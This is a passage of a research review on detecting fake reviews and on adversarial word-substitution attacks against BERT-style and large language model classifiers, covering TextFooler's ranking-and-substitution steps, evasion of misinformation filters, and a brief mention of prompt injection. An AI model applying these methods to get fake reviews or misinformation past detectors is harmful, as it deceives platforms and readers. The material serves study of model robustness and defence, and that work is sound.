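Only the first row isolates the effect of lying. The hotel dataset has the same design as the last row, and its classifiers reach about the same accuracy. This only suggests that they also pick up differences in source, since one dataset covers hotels and the other phones, and the classifiers differ. In Soldner and colleagues' phone data, the classifier separated honest Prolific reviews from Amazon reviews almost exactly as well as it separated dishonest ones, so lying added next to nothing once the source differed. Both honest and dishonest Prolific writers used "smartphone" and "camera" more often than Amazon's customers did.

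Soldner and colleagues acknowledge that some of the Amazon reviews may themselves be fake, because sellers have found ways around purchase verification. That would make the Amazon comparisons harder to interpret, but it would not affect the first row, where accuracy of 60% to 70% shows that lying changed the wording somewhat. The changes differed between positive and negative reviews. Honest negative reviews referred more to the past, and dishonest ones referred more to the present and to money, but none of these was among the five strongest differences in positive reviews.

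### Other websites and other lies

People who post fake reviews on a commercial website have more at stake than the dollar that Ott and colleagues paid for each fake. Yelp hides reviews that its filter finds suspicious but lets people read them. In *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013) treated the hidden reviews as fake and the visible ones as genuine. Following Ott and colleagues' set-up, they used reviews of popular Chicago hotels with four or five stars. A linear SVM on single words reached 67.6% accuracy on the Yelp reviews, compared with 87.8% when they ran the same method on Ott and colleagues' dataset.

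The cue words hardly transferred to Yelp. SVMs trained on the Mechanical Turk fakes classified only 53% to 55% of Yelp's reviews correctly, and recognised only about a third of the hidden ones. Replacing the TripAdvisor reviews in the training data with visible Yelp reviews made little difference. At least one cue seems to indicate the opposite on Yelp. In the hotel dataset, the LIWC category for words like "we" and "us" is evidence of a genuine review, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues list "us" among the words that Yelp's hidden hotel reviews overuse.

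Using the hotel cue words to spot fake reviews on Yelp is close to guessing. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the paid workers were poor at faking, and that real spammers take care to sound like other customers. But nobody outside Yelp knows how many of the hidden reviews are fake. When the researchers added information about reviewers' behaviour, such as how many reviews they posted in a day and how similar those reviews were, accuracy rose to about 86%. They suspect that Yelp's filter also uses this information. If so, the low accuracy from words alone may partly reflect how Yelp chooses what to hide.

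Soldner and colleagues note that deception classifiers also transferred poorly to new subjects, datasets and languages in earlier studies. This is probably partly because some vocabulary is tied to one kind of product or service. For example, Lai and colleagues point out that a review of a New York hotel could mention "Chicago" as part of a specific comparison. A classifier trained on the Chicago reviews would still count the word towards "fake". Soldner and colleagues argue that the way researchers collect the texts also matters.

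*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) tested whether text carries stable cues to deception when the honest and deceptive texts come from the same source. In the main design, each participant picked a statement that they firmly believed, such as one about where camels store fat, and explained why. They then wrote one argument for it and one for the opposite claim, which gave an honest and a deceptive text on the same subject. Across one English and two German collections, with about 2,800 texts in all, none of the linguistic features that earlier studies associate with lying correlated significantly with deception.

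Four older English collections did contain significant correlations, but they were weak and inconsistent. LIWC's "authenticity" score, for example, correlated with honesty in opinions on subjects such as abortion, but with deception in accounts of people's plans for the coming week. A fine-tuned relative of BERT scored nearly 0.8 on one of the opinion collections, where guessing scores about 0.5, but stayed near 0.5 on the new texts. GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model also scored near 0.5 on the new texts. Much stronger language models have appeared since, but the new texts lack the correlations regardless of which model is used.

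In the study by Velutharambath and colleagues, the writers risked nothing by lying, and arguments about camels leave little room for the spatial detail that reality monitoring predicts. The study therefore cannot rule out that descriptions of invented hotel stays read differently from descriptions of remembered ones. But its results are evidence against a general vocabulary of lying that a classifier could learn from one dataset and apply to another.

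### Why these cues are easy to edit away

Words that reflect the source of a text usually add little to its content. Everyone reading a review of the James Chicago Hotel knows which city it is in, so deleting "Chicago" removes no information. The classifier gives "Chicago" and "luxury" large weights because one group of writers used them more, but a writer in that group can tell the same story in the other group's words.

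Removing evidence for "fake" is easier than adding evidence for "genuine", because a writer who has never been to the hotel may get an added detail wrong. A bag-of-words model can't detect such errors, though, so "floor" lowers the score for "fake" even if the review gives the wrong floor for the room. Lai and Tan describe an extreme case in which a spammer copies a genuine review word for word. Any classifier that uses only the text must give the fake copy and the genuine original the same label.

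Whether an edit works also depends on the source of the classifier's training reviews. Arora and colleagues used this hotel dataset for their editing experiment. Deleting "Chicago" makes sense against a classifier trained on that dataset, but it might have no effect on one trained on Yelp's hidden reviews.

### What word counts leave open about BERT

Corpus analysis measures how words correlate with labels. It shows what a classifier could learn from those texts, but two classifiers trained on the same reviews can learn different things. This is true even of linear models. "Husband" often follows "my", so training can divide the weight between "my", "husband" and "my husband" in several ways with almost the same accuracy. We can see which division a linear model learned by reading its weights, which fully determine how it classifies a review.

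Unlike a linear SVM, BERT has no single weight for each word that we can inspect. On the 320 test reviews that Lai and colleagues used, BERT was right 90.9% of the time and a linear SVM 86.3%, a difference of about 15 reviews. BERT may have used word order or drawn more from the same words, and word counts can't show which. Lai and colleagues also found that people detected fakes better with highlights from the SVM than with highlights that LIME computed for BERT. Perhaps BERT relies on patterns that people find harder to apply, or perhaps LIME describes BERT badly. Counting how often "Chicago" appears in the training reviews can't settle this or show whether BERT relies on the word. Testing that requires removing the word from a review and checking whether the score changes.

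## Automated word-substitution attacks and the words they exploit

Programs can replace words in thousands of reviews and record how each change affects the classifier's output. Most published programs search for edits that change the label but keep the meaning, although human readers often think the meaning has changed. The programs usually start by identifying the words that most affect the classifier's output, so they also show how much an attacker can learn about the classifier without any published explanation of it.

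### TextFooler, step by step

Jin and colleagues call their attack program TextFooler. It first ranks the words of the text. For each word w in a text X with correct label Y, the program deletes w, submits the shortened text to the classifier and computes the word's importance:

I = P(Y | X) − P(Y | X without w).

If deleting a word changes the label, the program adds the rise in the new label's probability to the fall in the old label's. With only two labels, the rise equals the fall, so the word's importance is twice the fall. Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. If deleting "superb" lowers this to 0.70, the importance of "superb" is 0.20. If deleting "funny" lowers it to 0.40, the label flips and the importance of "funny" is 1.00. The program then drops function words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them would make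 the sentence ungrammatical.

It works down the ranking and treats each word as follows:

1. It looks up the 50 nearest words in a set of word vectors built so that synonyms lie close together, and keeps those with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
2. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and discards those that lower the text's similarity to the original too far. A separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, measures this similarity.
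4. It submits every surviving version to the classifier. If any of them changes the label, the program returns the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word.

One negative sentence in the tests read "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality". TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the classifier changed its label from negative to positive, even though the sentence was still a complaint.

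The ranking in the first stage is a local explanation that gives each word one number, and the attacker computes it with one query per word. Jin and colleagues tested how much the ranking helps by attacking BERT on single sentences about films, where it started with 86.0% accuracy. With the ranking, the attack cut accuracy to 11.5%. When the program replaced the same share of words in the same way but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%, so the ranking accounted for most of the drop.

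In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out a weakness in TextFooler's ranking. TextFooler ranks the words only once, but deleting a word changes the context of all the others, and each word's importance shifts as the program edits the text. Their own program replaces more words than it is allowed to, then restores the originals that turn out to matter least.

### The results of 2019

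Jin and colleagues attacked BERT and two older kinds of network, WordCNN and WordLSTM, using 1,000 test texts from each collection. WordCNN detects patterns in windows of three to five words, and WordLSTM processes the words in sequence. The table gives results for BERT and WordCNN.

| Texts | Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | BERT | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
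| Film reviews (IMDB) | WordCNN | 89.2% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | BERT | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| News articles, real or fake | BERT | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% |
| News articles, real or fake | WordCNN | 96.7% | 15.9% | 11.0% |

BERT misclassified 9.1% of the film reviews before any edit, and the attack reversed about 85% of its correct classifications. The attack changed about 13 words in an average review, compared with seven or eight for WordCNN. It needed an average of 1,134 queries per film review and 4,403 per news article, far more than most websites would allow one user.

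Retraining BERT on edited texts with their correct labels helped only a little. Accuracy under attack on the single sentences from film reviews rose from 11.5% to 18.7%, and TextFooler had to change 21.0% of the words instead of 16.7%.

Jin and colleagues found news harder to attack than reviews, mostly because their program had trouble making fake articles look real to the classifier. It easily made real articles look fake. They say only that this difference matches intuition. One possible reason is that almost any clumsy substitution makes an article read less like professional reporting, while few synonyms make it read more like it. Someone trying to get fake news past a filter needs to make fake articles look real, so the average accuracy after attack overstates how much the program would help them.

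*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) kept the two stages but took its substitutes from a second copy of BERT, without the fine-tuning, which proposes words that fit the position in the sentence. The program leaves the original word visible because, if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", BERT could just as easily propose "dog". BERT also doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so the program removes known antonyms when it attacks sentiment classifiers.

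The attack cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, using 454 queries per review. On the news articles it cut accuracy to 15.5% by changing 1.1% of the words, or about ten in an average article of 885. Li and colleagues conclude that the classifier tends to base its label for a long text on only a few words. That may be right, but the attack doesn't establish it, because each edit both removes a word and adds one. Ten edits can flip a label because the classifier relied on the ten original words or because the ten new words strongly favor the other label.

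### Rarer words

The new words do have something in common. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) compared how often the replaced words and their substitutes occurred in the training reviews. They ran four attacks on RoBERTa, a model with BERT's design and longer pre-training. Two were published programs. Genetic evolves a set of edited texts, and PWWS ranks swaps by their effect on the model's confidence. The other two were simple baselines. Random picks both the word and its synonym at random, while Prioritized picks the word at random and then the synonym that lowers confidence most.

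The table gives the results for film reviews, on which RoBERTa's normal accuracy was 93.4%. Frequencies are given as natural logarithms, so a word that scores 1 lower is about 2.7 times rarer. Cohen's d expresses the gap in standard deviations, and a value of 0.8 counts as large.

| Attack | Replaced words | Substitutes | Cohen's d | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 87.3% |
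| Prioritized | 7.6 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 41.5% |
| Genetic | 6.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 47.7% |
| PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 41.0% |

In the Genetic attack, the typical substitute was about 16 times rarer than the word it replaced. The gap remained after excluding words that RoBERTa never saw during fine-tuning, with d between 0.9 and 1.3 on film reviews and between 0.4 and 0.6 on single sentences. Every comparison had a Bayes factor above 10⁵⁵, meaning that the data were over 10⁵⁵ times more probable if the frequencies differed than if they did not.

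However, rare words alone do little to lower accuracy. Random and Prioritized inserted almost equally rare words, but Random left accuracy at 87.3% while Prioritized cut it to 41.5%. The gap in frequency between the original words and their replacements was also widest for Random, the weakest attack. Most of this gap probably comes from the thesaurus, since the synonyms of a common word are usually less common. Successful attacks differ in that they try many of these rare words and keep the ones that change the score.

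This suggests that the classifier hasn't learned to respond to praise as such, because a rarer word of praise would then work as well as a common one. It saw "smart" in many labelled reviews and "impertinent" in few, so its response to the rare word depends more on pre-training and chance. When Mozes and colleagues allowed only substitutes as common as the original words, the attacks became much weaker. But this restriction also left fewer substitutes to choose from, so the test can't separate that effect from the effect of word frequency.

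The rare words these attacks insert make them easier to catch. Mozes and colleagues replaced uncommon words in incoming texts with more common synonyms and flagged a text if the classifier's confidence then fell sharply. On film reviews, this caught 76% of the successful PWWS edits and wrongly flagged 9% of untouched reviews. In one case, PWWS had replaced "smart" and "sweet" in "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" with "impertinent" and "odoriferous", which moved RoBERTa from 99.9% positive to 56.3% negative, and the defence restored both original words.

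### What a changed label establishes

The successful attack on the romantic comedy example proves that the two replacements together changed the label, since nothing else in the text was different.

These substitutions don't show that RoBERTa relied on "smart" and "sweet", because the replacements themselves may have lowered the score. In a linear model, replacing "smart" with "impertinent" would lower the score by 3 whether their weights were 3 and 0 or 0 and −3. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter would have to delete "smart" without replacing it and, separately, insert "impertinent" while keeping "smart". When an attack makes several replacements, undoing them one at a time would also help, since a greedy search doesn't check whether its earlier changes are still needed.

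One changed label does not establish that a model learned a word-level feature, because such a feature has to move the score in a consistent direction across texts. An attack program may try a thousand versions of a review and report the one that worked, but the same swap may do nothing in the next review. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier program that derived fixed replacement rules from several classifiers and applied them to every text. They report that its success rate was low, which they attribute to rules that did not account for differences between texts.

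A failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is robust, because the attack tries only some of the possible substitutions. *S-GBT* (2026) defines certified robustness as the label staying the same under every combination of allowed replacements. A 20-word sentence with eight synonyms for each word has 9²⁰ combinations, or about 12 billion billion, while TextFooler tried an average of 166 versions of each film sentence against BERT.

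### One-word edits

Attacks that search more widely can find smaller edits, which are easier to interpret. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) extends a program that keeps many partly edited versions of a text, usually between 10 and 60, where TextFooler keeps one. At each step, the program edits all of them further and keeps the most promising. It can also delete a word or leave it unchanged. The targets were a BiLSTM (a small network that reads the text in both directions), BERT, and a RoBERTa model already trained on attacked texts. All three classified five kinds of text for misinformation, including partisan news, rumours on Twitter and claims about Covid-19.

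The program succeeded on 6,503 of the texts (97%). Fazla and colleagues report that most of these successes needed only one substitution, but their other counts imply about 2,350 single-word successes, or 36%, so these may not have been the majority.

With edits of one to three words, the program fooled the BiLSTM most often, then BERT, then RoBERTa. With edits of four or more words, the order was reversed. The program's success rate was at least 97% against all three models, except on rumours, where it was 80% against BERT and 87% against RoBERTa. Where the totals were nearly equal, a model that was fooled less often by short edits had more texts left to be fooled by long ones. RoBERTa's higher count for long edits therefore reflects its resistance to short ones and isn't evidence that it is weaker against long edits.

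The program repeatedly inserted the same words: "facts" in 559 cases, "advertisement" in 488, "caps" in 301 and "nazis" in 137. Fazla and colleagues suggest that "facts" makes a text look factual to the classifier and that "advertisement" makes it look commercial. Repetition across hundreds of texts is better evidence of a word-level feature than a single successful edit. It isn't conclusive, because a language model proposed the substitutes and may have tended to propose these words anyway. The edits could also be absurd, as when the program changed "stopped being together" to "stopped being pants" in a sentence about the band Rage Against the Machine.

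### Newer classifiers, and attacks written by language models

More accurate classifiers have not reliably been harder to fool. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduces BODEGA, a benchmark that runs eight attack programs on four misinformation tasks. The benchmark's 2024 version includes classifiers built on Google's Gemma language models, which have up to 7 billion parameters. For each text, BODEGA multiplies three numbers: whether the label changed, how similar the edited text is to the original in meaning, and how similar it is letter by letter. A higher average means a more vulnerable classifier.

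The table gives the score of the best attack in each case. In the "selected" tests, the programs attacked only some of the texts.

| Task | BERT, all texts | Gemma 7B, all texts | BERT, selected | Gemma 7B, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

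Przybyła and colleagues conclude from the selected tests that the newer models are usually more vulnerable than BERT, by as much as 27% in fact-checking. The full table is more mixed. Gemma 7B was more vulnerable than BERT in five of the eight comparisons but much less vulnerable on partisan news, and the small BiLSTM was the most vulnerable model. Size may not explain the differences between Gemma and BERT, because BERT's fine-tuning adjusted the whole model, while Gemma's used a method that needs fewer computing resources and reduces numerical precision.

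Some successful edits suggest that the classifiers use features that have little to do with misinformation. A BiLSTM propaganda classifier labeled a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" as propaganda with 95% confidence. After an attack replaced "Despite" with "Given", it labeled the sentence as non-propaganda. In another example, replacing "homes" with "houses" changed the label. In fact-checking, replacing a comma with a question mark was sometimes enough to change the label. Przybyła and colleagues infer that the propaganda classifier relies on style.

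Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, asked language models to rephrase each part of a text. Their program, TREPAT, then split every rephrasing into small changes, such as "has caused" for "is resulting in", and searched for a combination that changed the classifier's label. The attack worked best on news and encyclopaedia text when the prompt asked for an informal style, and on Twitter threads when it asked for a formal one. The differences between prompts were small, but they are what one would expect if the classifiers had learned the usual style of each source.

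TREPAT's main advantage is that it needs few queries. The researchers allowed 50 per text, because social media sites are thought to accept between 10 and 100 posts a day from one user. BERT-ATTACK needs a query for every word before it can replace any, so on news articles averaging 709 words it ran out of queries and never succeeded. TREPAT changed BERT's label on 19% of those articles. On the fact-checking texts, it succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 31% for BERT-ATTACK. Submitting the rephrasings whole worked on 30% of the news articles and 64% of the fact-checking texts, but this rewrites the text instead of editing words. With 250 queries, a version of BeamAttack did better than both.

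The older classifiers remain vulnerable. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, attacked them with a program that evolves a population of lists of word replacements. The program favours lists that bring the classifier closer to an error, combines pairs of them, and adds a new replacement at a random position, choosing a word that fits the four words on either side. It doesn't need to rank the words because selection gradually keeps the replacements that help.

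On single sentences about films, the evolved edits cut WordCNN's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8% and BERT's from 84.2% to 19.5%, changing about a fifth of the words. Another program, BAE, which also uses BERT to propose words, cut accuracy to 27.6% for WordCNN and 36.5% for BERT, but changed only about 13% of the words. In 2019, TextFooler had cut accuracy further on the same kind of sentence, to 2.8% for WordCNN and 11.5% for BERT, while changing fewer words than the evolved edits did. The comparison is rough because the samples and settings differed. The 2026 results are evidence that these classifiers remain easy to fool, but not that attacks on them have improved.

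### Large language models as the classifier

*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) targets large language models that developers prompt for a label without fine-tuning. These models may return only the label, without the confidence values that TextFooler needs.

*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only the classifier's output labels. The program replaces random words with synonyms until the label changes, then restores as many of the original words as it can. It then repeatedly proposes new synonyms at the positions that still differ. To decide which proposals to test on the classifier, it counts how often each position appears in edits that change the label. These counts are a kind of explanation, built from labels alone. Guo and colleagues tested six models, including BERT, Llama 2 and GPT-4o, and report that the program beat earlier label-only attacks on all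 of their measures.

An attacker can also develop edits on other models first. Liu and colleagues use a group of classifiers they run themselves, and submit only the most promising edits to the target. They report higher success rates than earlier methods against large language models and two commercial services, from Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud. An edit that also works on a model the attacker never studied must exploit something the models share.

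Jin and colleagues had already found in 2019 that edits made to fool one model carried over moderately to others, though the extent varied between models. WordCNN correctly labelled 89.2% of unedited film reviews, but only 74.9% of the edited reviews that had fooled WordLSTM and 84.1% of those that had fooled BERT. BERT's accuracy fell only from 90.9% on unedited reviews to 90.2% on those that had fooled WordCNN. TextFooler isn't designed to find edits that carry over, since it stops at the first one that fools its target, whereas Liu and colleagues look for edits that work on several models at once.

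Llama 2 and GPT-4o are old by the standards of late 2026, so attacks on them can't establish how current models respond when a word is replaced with a synonym. Certification can't yet establish this either. *CluCERT* (2025) applies certification to sentiment classification by the even older ChatGPT-3.5, and has to generate 1,000 substituted versions of every text.

Large language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts an instruction into the text the model is supposed to classify. Bag-of-words models don't have this weakness because they can't follow instructions. In *Semantics as a Shield* (2025), prompt injection cut GPT-5's accuracy as a sentiment classifier from 93.0% to 47.5%, but the older GPT-4o's only from 90.5% to 85.0%. These attacks don't show which words a model treats as signs of praise or complaint, because they work by giving it something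 other than the review to respond to.

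## Whether the edits keep the meaning, according to human readers

When an edit changes a classifier's label, the new label is an error only if the correct answer stayed the same. Programs such as TextFooler check this only with automatic similarity measures. Human readers can check it directly, but their judgments vary widely. One group of researchers estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserve the meaning, while another found that 93% preserve the sentiment.

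### Rating one substitution at a time

In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran four attack programs against BERT on short Yelp reviews and on news items that the classifier sorted by topic. They took 100 substitutions from each program and showed each one to five crowdworkers, with the changed word highlighted in a few words of context. The workers rated how strongly they agreed that the change preserved the fragment's meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") through 5 ("somewhat agree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

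| Program | Average rating | Substitutions rated 5 or higher | Estimated share of successful attacks that keep the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | slightly less than 4% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

The last column is the source of the claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve meaning. It is a calculation, because the workers rated single substitutions and never a whole edited text. Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every substitution in it would get at least a 5. If q is the share of substitutions that pass and p(i) is the share of successful attacks with i substitutions, the share of valid attacks is roughly

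p(1)q + p(2)q² + p(3)q³ + …

For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so an attack has a 24% chance of being valid with one substitution, about 6% with two, and about 1% with three. Most attacks change more than two words. When the researchers ran TextFooler on Yelp's training reviews, only 26% of the edited texts differed from the original by one or two words.

The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate of how many attacks pass too high, partly because a reader who sees several changes at once is less likely to accept them all. But the estimate could also be too low if good substitutions tend to occur in the same texts.

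Such ratings also depend on the instructions. In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence. The researchers then added a note that two words can fit the same context without meaning the same thing.

### Why the programs' own checks miss bad substitutions

PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense, yet its average rating fell from 3.83 for isolated word pairs to 2.70 in context. The rating fell because PWWS ignores which sense a word has in the sentence, as Chiang and Lee (2022) explain in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* In "I highly recommend it", the verb expresses a good opinion, and WordNet's synonym for that sense is "commend". But "recommend" can also mean to push for something, and the synonyms for that sense include "urge". Of 26,600 substitutions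 PWWS made in news items, 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense and 75.4% were synonyms in a wrong one. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, such as a different tense.

Programs that choose replacements using word vectors or BERT start with even worse candidates. Among the 30 nearest neighbours of a word in the vector space that TextFooler uses, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.2 synonyms in the right sense, 1.0 in a wrong sense and 1.6 other forms of the word. The other 27 were not synonyms. BERT's top 30 proposals contained fewer synonyms and occasionally an antonym.

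The programs therefore depend on their filters. Chiang and Lee tested how well a threshold on word similarity separates right-sense synonyms from other words, using a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The threshold scored 0.98 against antonyms and at least 0.90 against random words, but only 0.63 against wrong-sense synonyms. The vector space has one vector per word, so "urge" is equally close to "recommend" in a film review and in a travel warning. The score was 0.43 against other forms of the same word, so a stricter threshold tends to keep "recommends" and discard "commend".

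Sentence similarity has a different weakness. When two texts share most of their words, the score hardly depends on what the remaining words mean. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. After ten replacements with random common words, the average similarity was still around 0.8, and many programs use a threshold of about 0.85 or lower.

Chiang and Lee checked replacement words against WordNet and did not ask human raters. A word can express the same opinion without being a listed synonym, so their figures probably understate how many replacements would be acceptable in a review.

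### What BERT does with stricter limits and better training

Hauser and colleagues argue that the attacks succeed mainly because they give BERT poor text, and that BERT can learn to handle such text. They tested this with a two-step defence. During fine-tuning, they replaced the most influential 40% of the words in each text with random neighbours from the vector space and added the altered copy to the training data. To classify a new text, they made eight copies, replaced a random 40% of the words in each, and added up BERT's scores for the copies.

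The first step cut TextFooler's success rate on Yelp reviews from 90.5% to 29.8%, and the second cut it to 4.4%. Accuracy on unedited reviews fell only from 97.3% to 96.6%. PWWS and BERT-ATTACK also ended below 5%, but only after the researchers had restricted them to substitutes above a minimum word similarity, as TextFooler already was. That restriction alone had cut BERT-ATTACK's success on Yelp from 93.5% to 49.5%. The attacks also did not search against the defence's second step, so an attacker who could query the whole system might do better, although the random replacements would make the search harder.

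TextFooler's success also depends on a loophole in its similarity check, which compares each new version of a text with the previous version, so the text can drift from the original in small steps. When Hauser and colleagues made the check compare every version with the original, TextFooler's success rate on Yelp against an undefended BERT fell to 49.2%. Much stricter thresholds reduced it to 11.1%.

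We can still learn something about BERT from the substitutions. As in the attacks on RoBERTa, the inserted words were much rarer than those they replaced, with a median of 19 occurrences in Yelp's training reviews against 4,240. Also, about 73% of the words that TextFooler removed were relatively more common in reviews with the correct label, compared with 45% of those it inserted. Hauser and colleagues remark that nobody would be surprised if such edits fooled a bag-of-words model.

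### People and programs editing the same film reviews

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked whether people could find better edits than programs. They recruited 43 crowdworkers to attack a RoBERTa model that labelled 93.8% of film reviews correctly. After some practice, each worker received four reviews, which gave 170 usable cases. The workers could replace single words but not insert or delete words, and they had to preserve the meaning and grammar. Workers saw the model's new confidence after each attempt, and the researchers asked for at least 15 attempts per review.

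The screen also highlighted each word according to how much the model's confidence changed when an unknown token replaced it. These highlights are a local explanation, much like the word ranking that TextFooler computes. Workers could switch them off, but the experiment had no group without them, so it can't show how much they helped.

A separate group of people then rated the sentiment of each edited review on a five-point scale. The researchers counted the sentiment as preserved if the average rating fell on the same side of the midpoint as the original label. They ran four programs on the same 170 reviews. The programs included Genetic and SememePSO, which both evolve sets of edited texts.

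| Editor | Label changed | Sentiment kept, if label changed | Both | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 10.9 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |

The "both" column is the product of the two columns before it. It is approximate because the researchers left out texts whose average rating was exactly at the midpoint. The query counts cover only successful edits that kept the sentiment.

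In these edits, people changed roughly 8% of the words, about as many as TextFooler did. But across all their successful edits, they moved the average sentiment rating by 1.15 points, compared with 0.28 for TextFooler. The screen rewarded any edit that lowered the model's confidence, and weakening the reviewer's opinion may be the easiest way to do that. In a practice round without the rule about meaning, workers changed the label 86% of the time. Researchers with experience in language processing succeeded less often than the crowdworkers. Among edits that kept the sentiment, raters found the human edits no more natural than the programs' edits.

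The clearest human advantage was needing fewer queries, but the figure of 10.9 excludes those used to compute the highlights. Computing them takes one query per word, or about 200 for a typical film review. An attacker would need these extra queries unless the highlights were already available as a published explanation.

### Why the two sets of ratings disagree

One of the film reviews called the film "one of the dullest movies" the writer had ever seen. TextFooler replaced "dullest" with "neatest", and RoBERTa changed its label to positive. Hauser and colleagues' raters would presumably have said that this one change did not preserve the meaning. But the raters who read the edited review gave it 1.0 for sentiment, the most negative score possible, because the rest of the review still made the writer's opinion plain. RoBERTa's new label was therefore wrong, even though "neatest" is a bad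 synonym for "dullest".

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked the same 378 people both kinds of question. The participants judged film and business reviews of up to 50 words that nine programs had edited. They identified the correct sentiment for 71.9% of the edited texts, compared with 88.8% of unedited ones. For texts edited by TextFooler, they did so 85.9% of the time, which was not significantly lower than for unedited texts. Yet when participants saw TextFooler's edits beside the originals, they rated how well the edits preserved the meaning at only 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 4. The difference between the questions could therefore explain much of the disagreement between the earlier studies.

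| What people judged | Study | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a fragment after one substitution | Hauser and colleagues | 24% rated as kept |
| Meaning of a short text, beside the original | Dyrmishi and colleagues | 2.47 out of 4 |
| Sentiment of a short edited text | Dyrmishi and colleagues | 85.9% correct |
| Sentiment of a whole edited film review | Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues | 93% kept |

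Edits also seem more likely to keep the meaning of long texts, because a long review has more unedited words to convey the opinion. BAE's edits kept the sentiment of 82% of the film reviews in the 2021 study, but Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants correctly labelled only 55.4% of the short texts it edited, barely better than guessing. In a newer test, Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label texts edited by five programs that had access only to the classifier's labels. Volunteers were right on 63% to 70% of single sentences about films. On whole film reviews, they were right on 87% to 91% for four of the programs and 64% for the fifth.

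Guo and colleagues report no human score for the unedited texts, but they also gave the task to GPT-4o. It correctly labelled 91.5% of the original sentences and 66.2% of those that their own program had edited. For whole reviews, it correctly labelled 93.3% of the originals and 91.9% of the edited versions. Attack success rates therefore probably overstate BERT's errors more on single sentences than on long reviews, and some of the most dramatic rates come from single sentences.

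To judge whether a sentiment classifier made an error, it is enough to compare its label with the one human readers give the edited text. An attacker may also need the text to seem unaltered, because a review that fools a classifier may not persuade customers if they suspect a computer changed it. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the edited texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals.

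### Factual claims and edits written by language models

Small changes do more damage to the meaning of factual claims. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which six teams attacked misinformation classifiers. Raters compared 100 of each team's successful edits with the originals, all from a task that pairs a claim with evidence from Wikipedia. Three teams that mainly replaced words kept the meaning in only 7%, 11% and 14% of cases. The teams with 7% and 11% had come second and first in the automatic ranking, and their edits in this task had averaged 0.84 and 0.82 out of 1 on the automatic measure of meaning preservation.

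The entry with 7% was BeamAttack, a program by Fazla and colleagues. Raters judged that 63% of its edits changed the meaning and 30% made no sense. Fazla and colleagues suspect that the changes in meaning came from the program's language model, which proposes words that fit the context, including antonyms. They attribute much of the nonsense to deleting words. In fact-checking, a changed meaning can also change the correct answer, as when an edit changes the year of an event from 1990 to 1991.

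TREPAT, a program by Przybyła and colleagues, takes its edits from a language model's rephrasings. They had two linguists compare its edits with those of the best older program for each task. When the linguists had a preference, they judged TREPAT's version closer in meaning to the original in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. These judgments are relative, so both versions may have changed the meaning.

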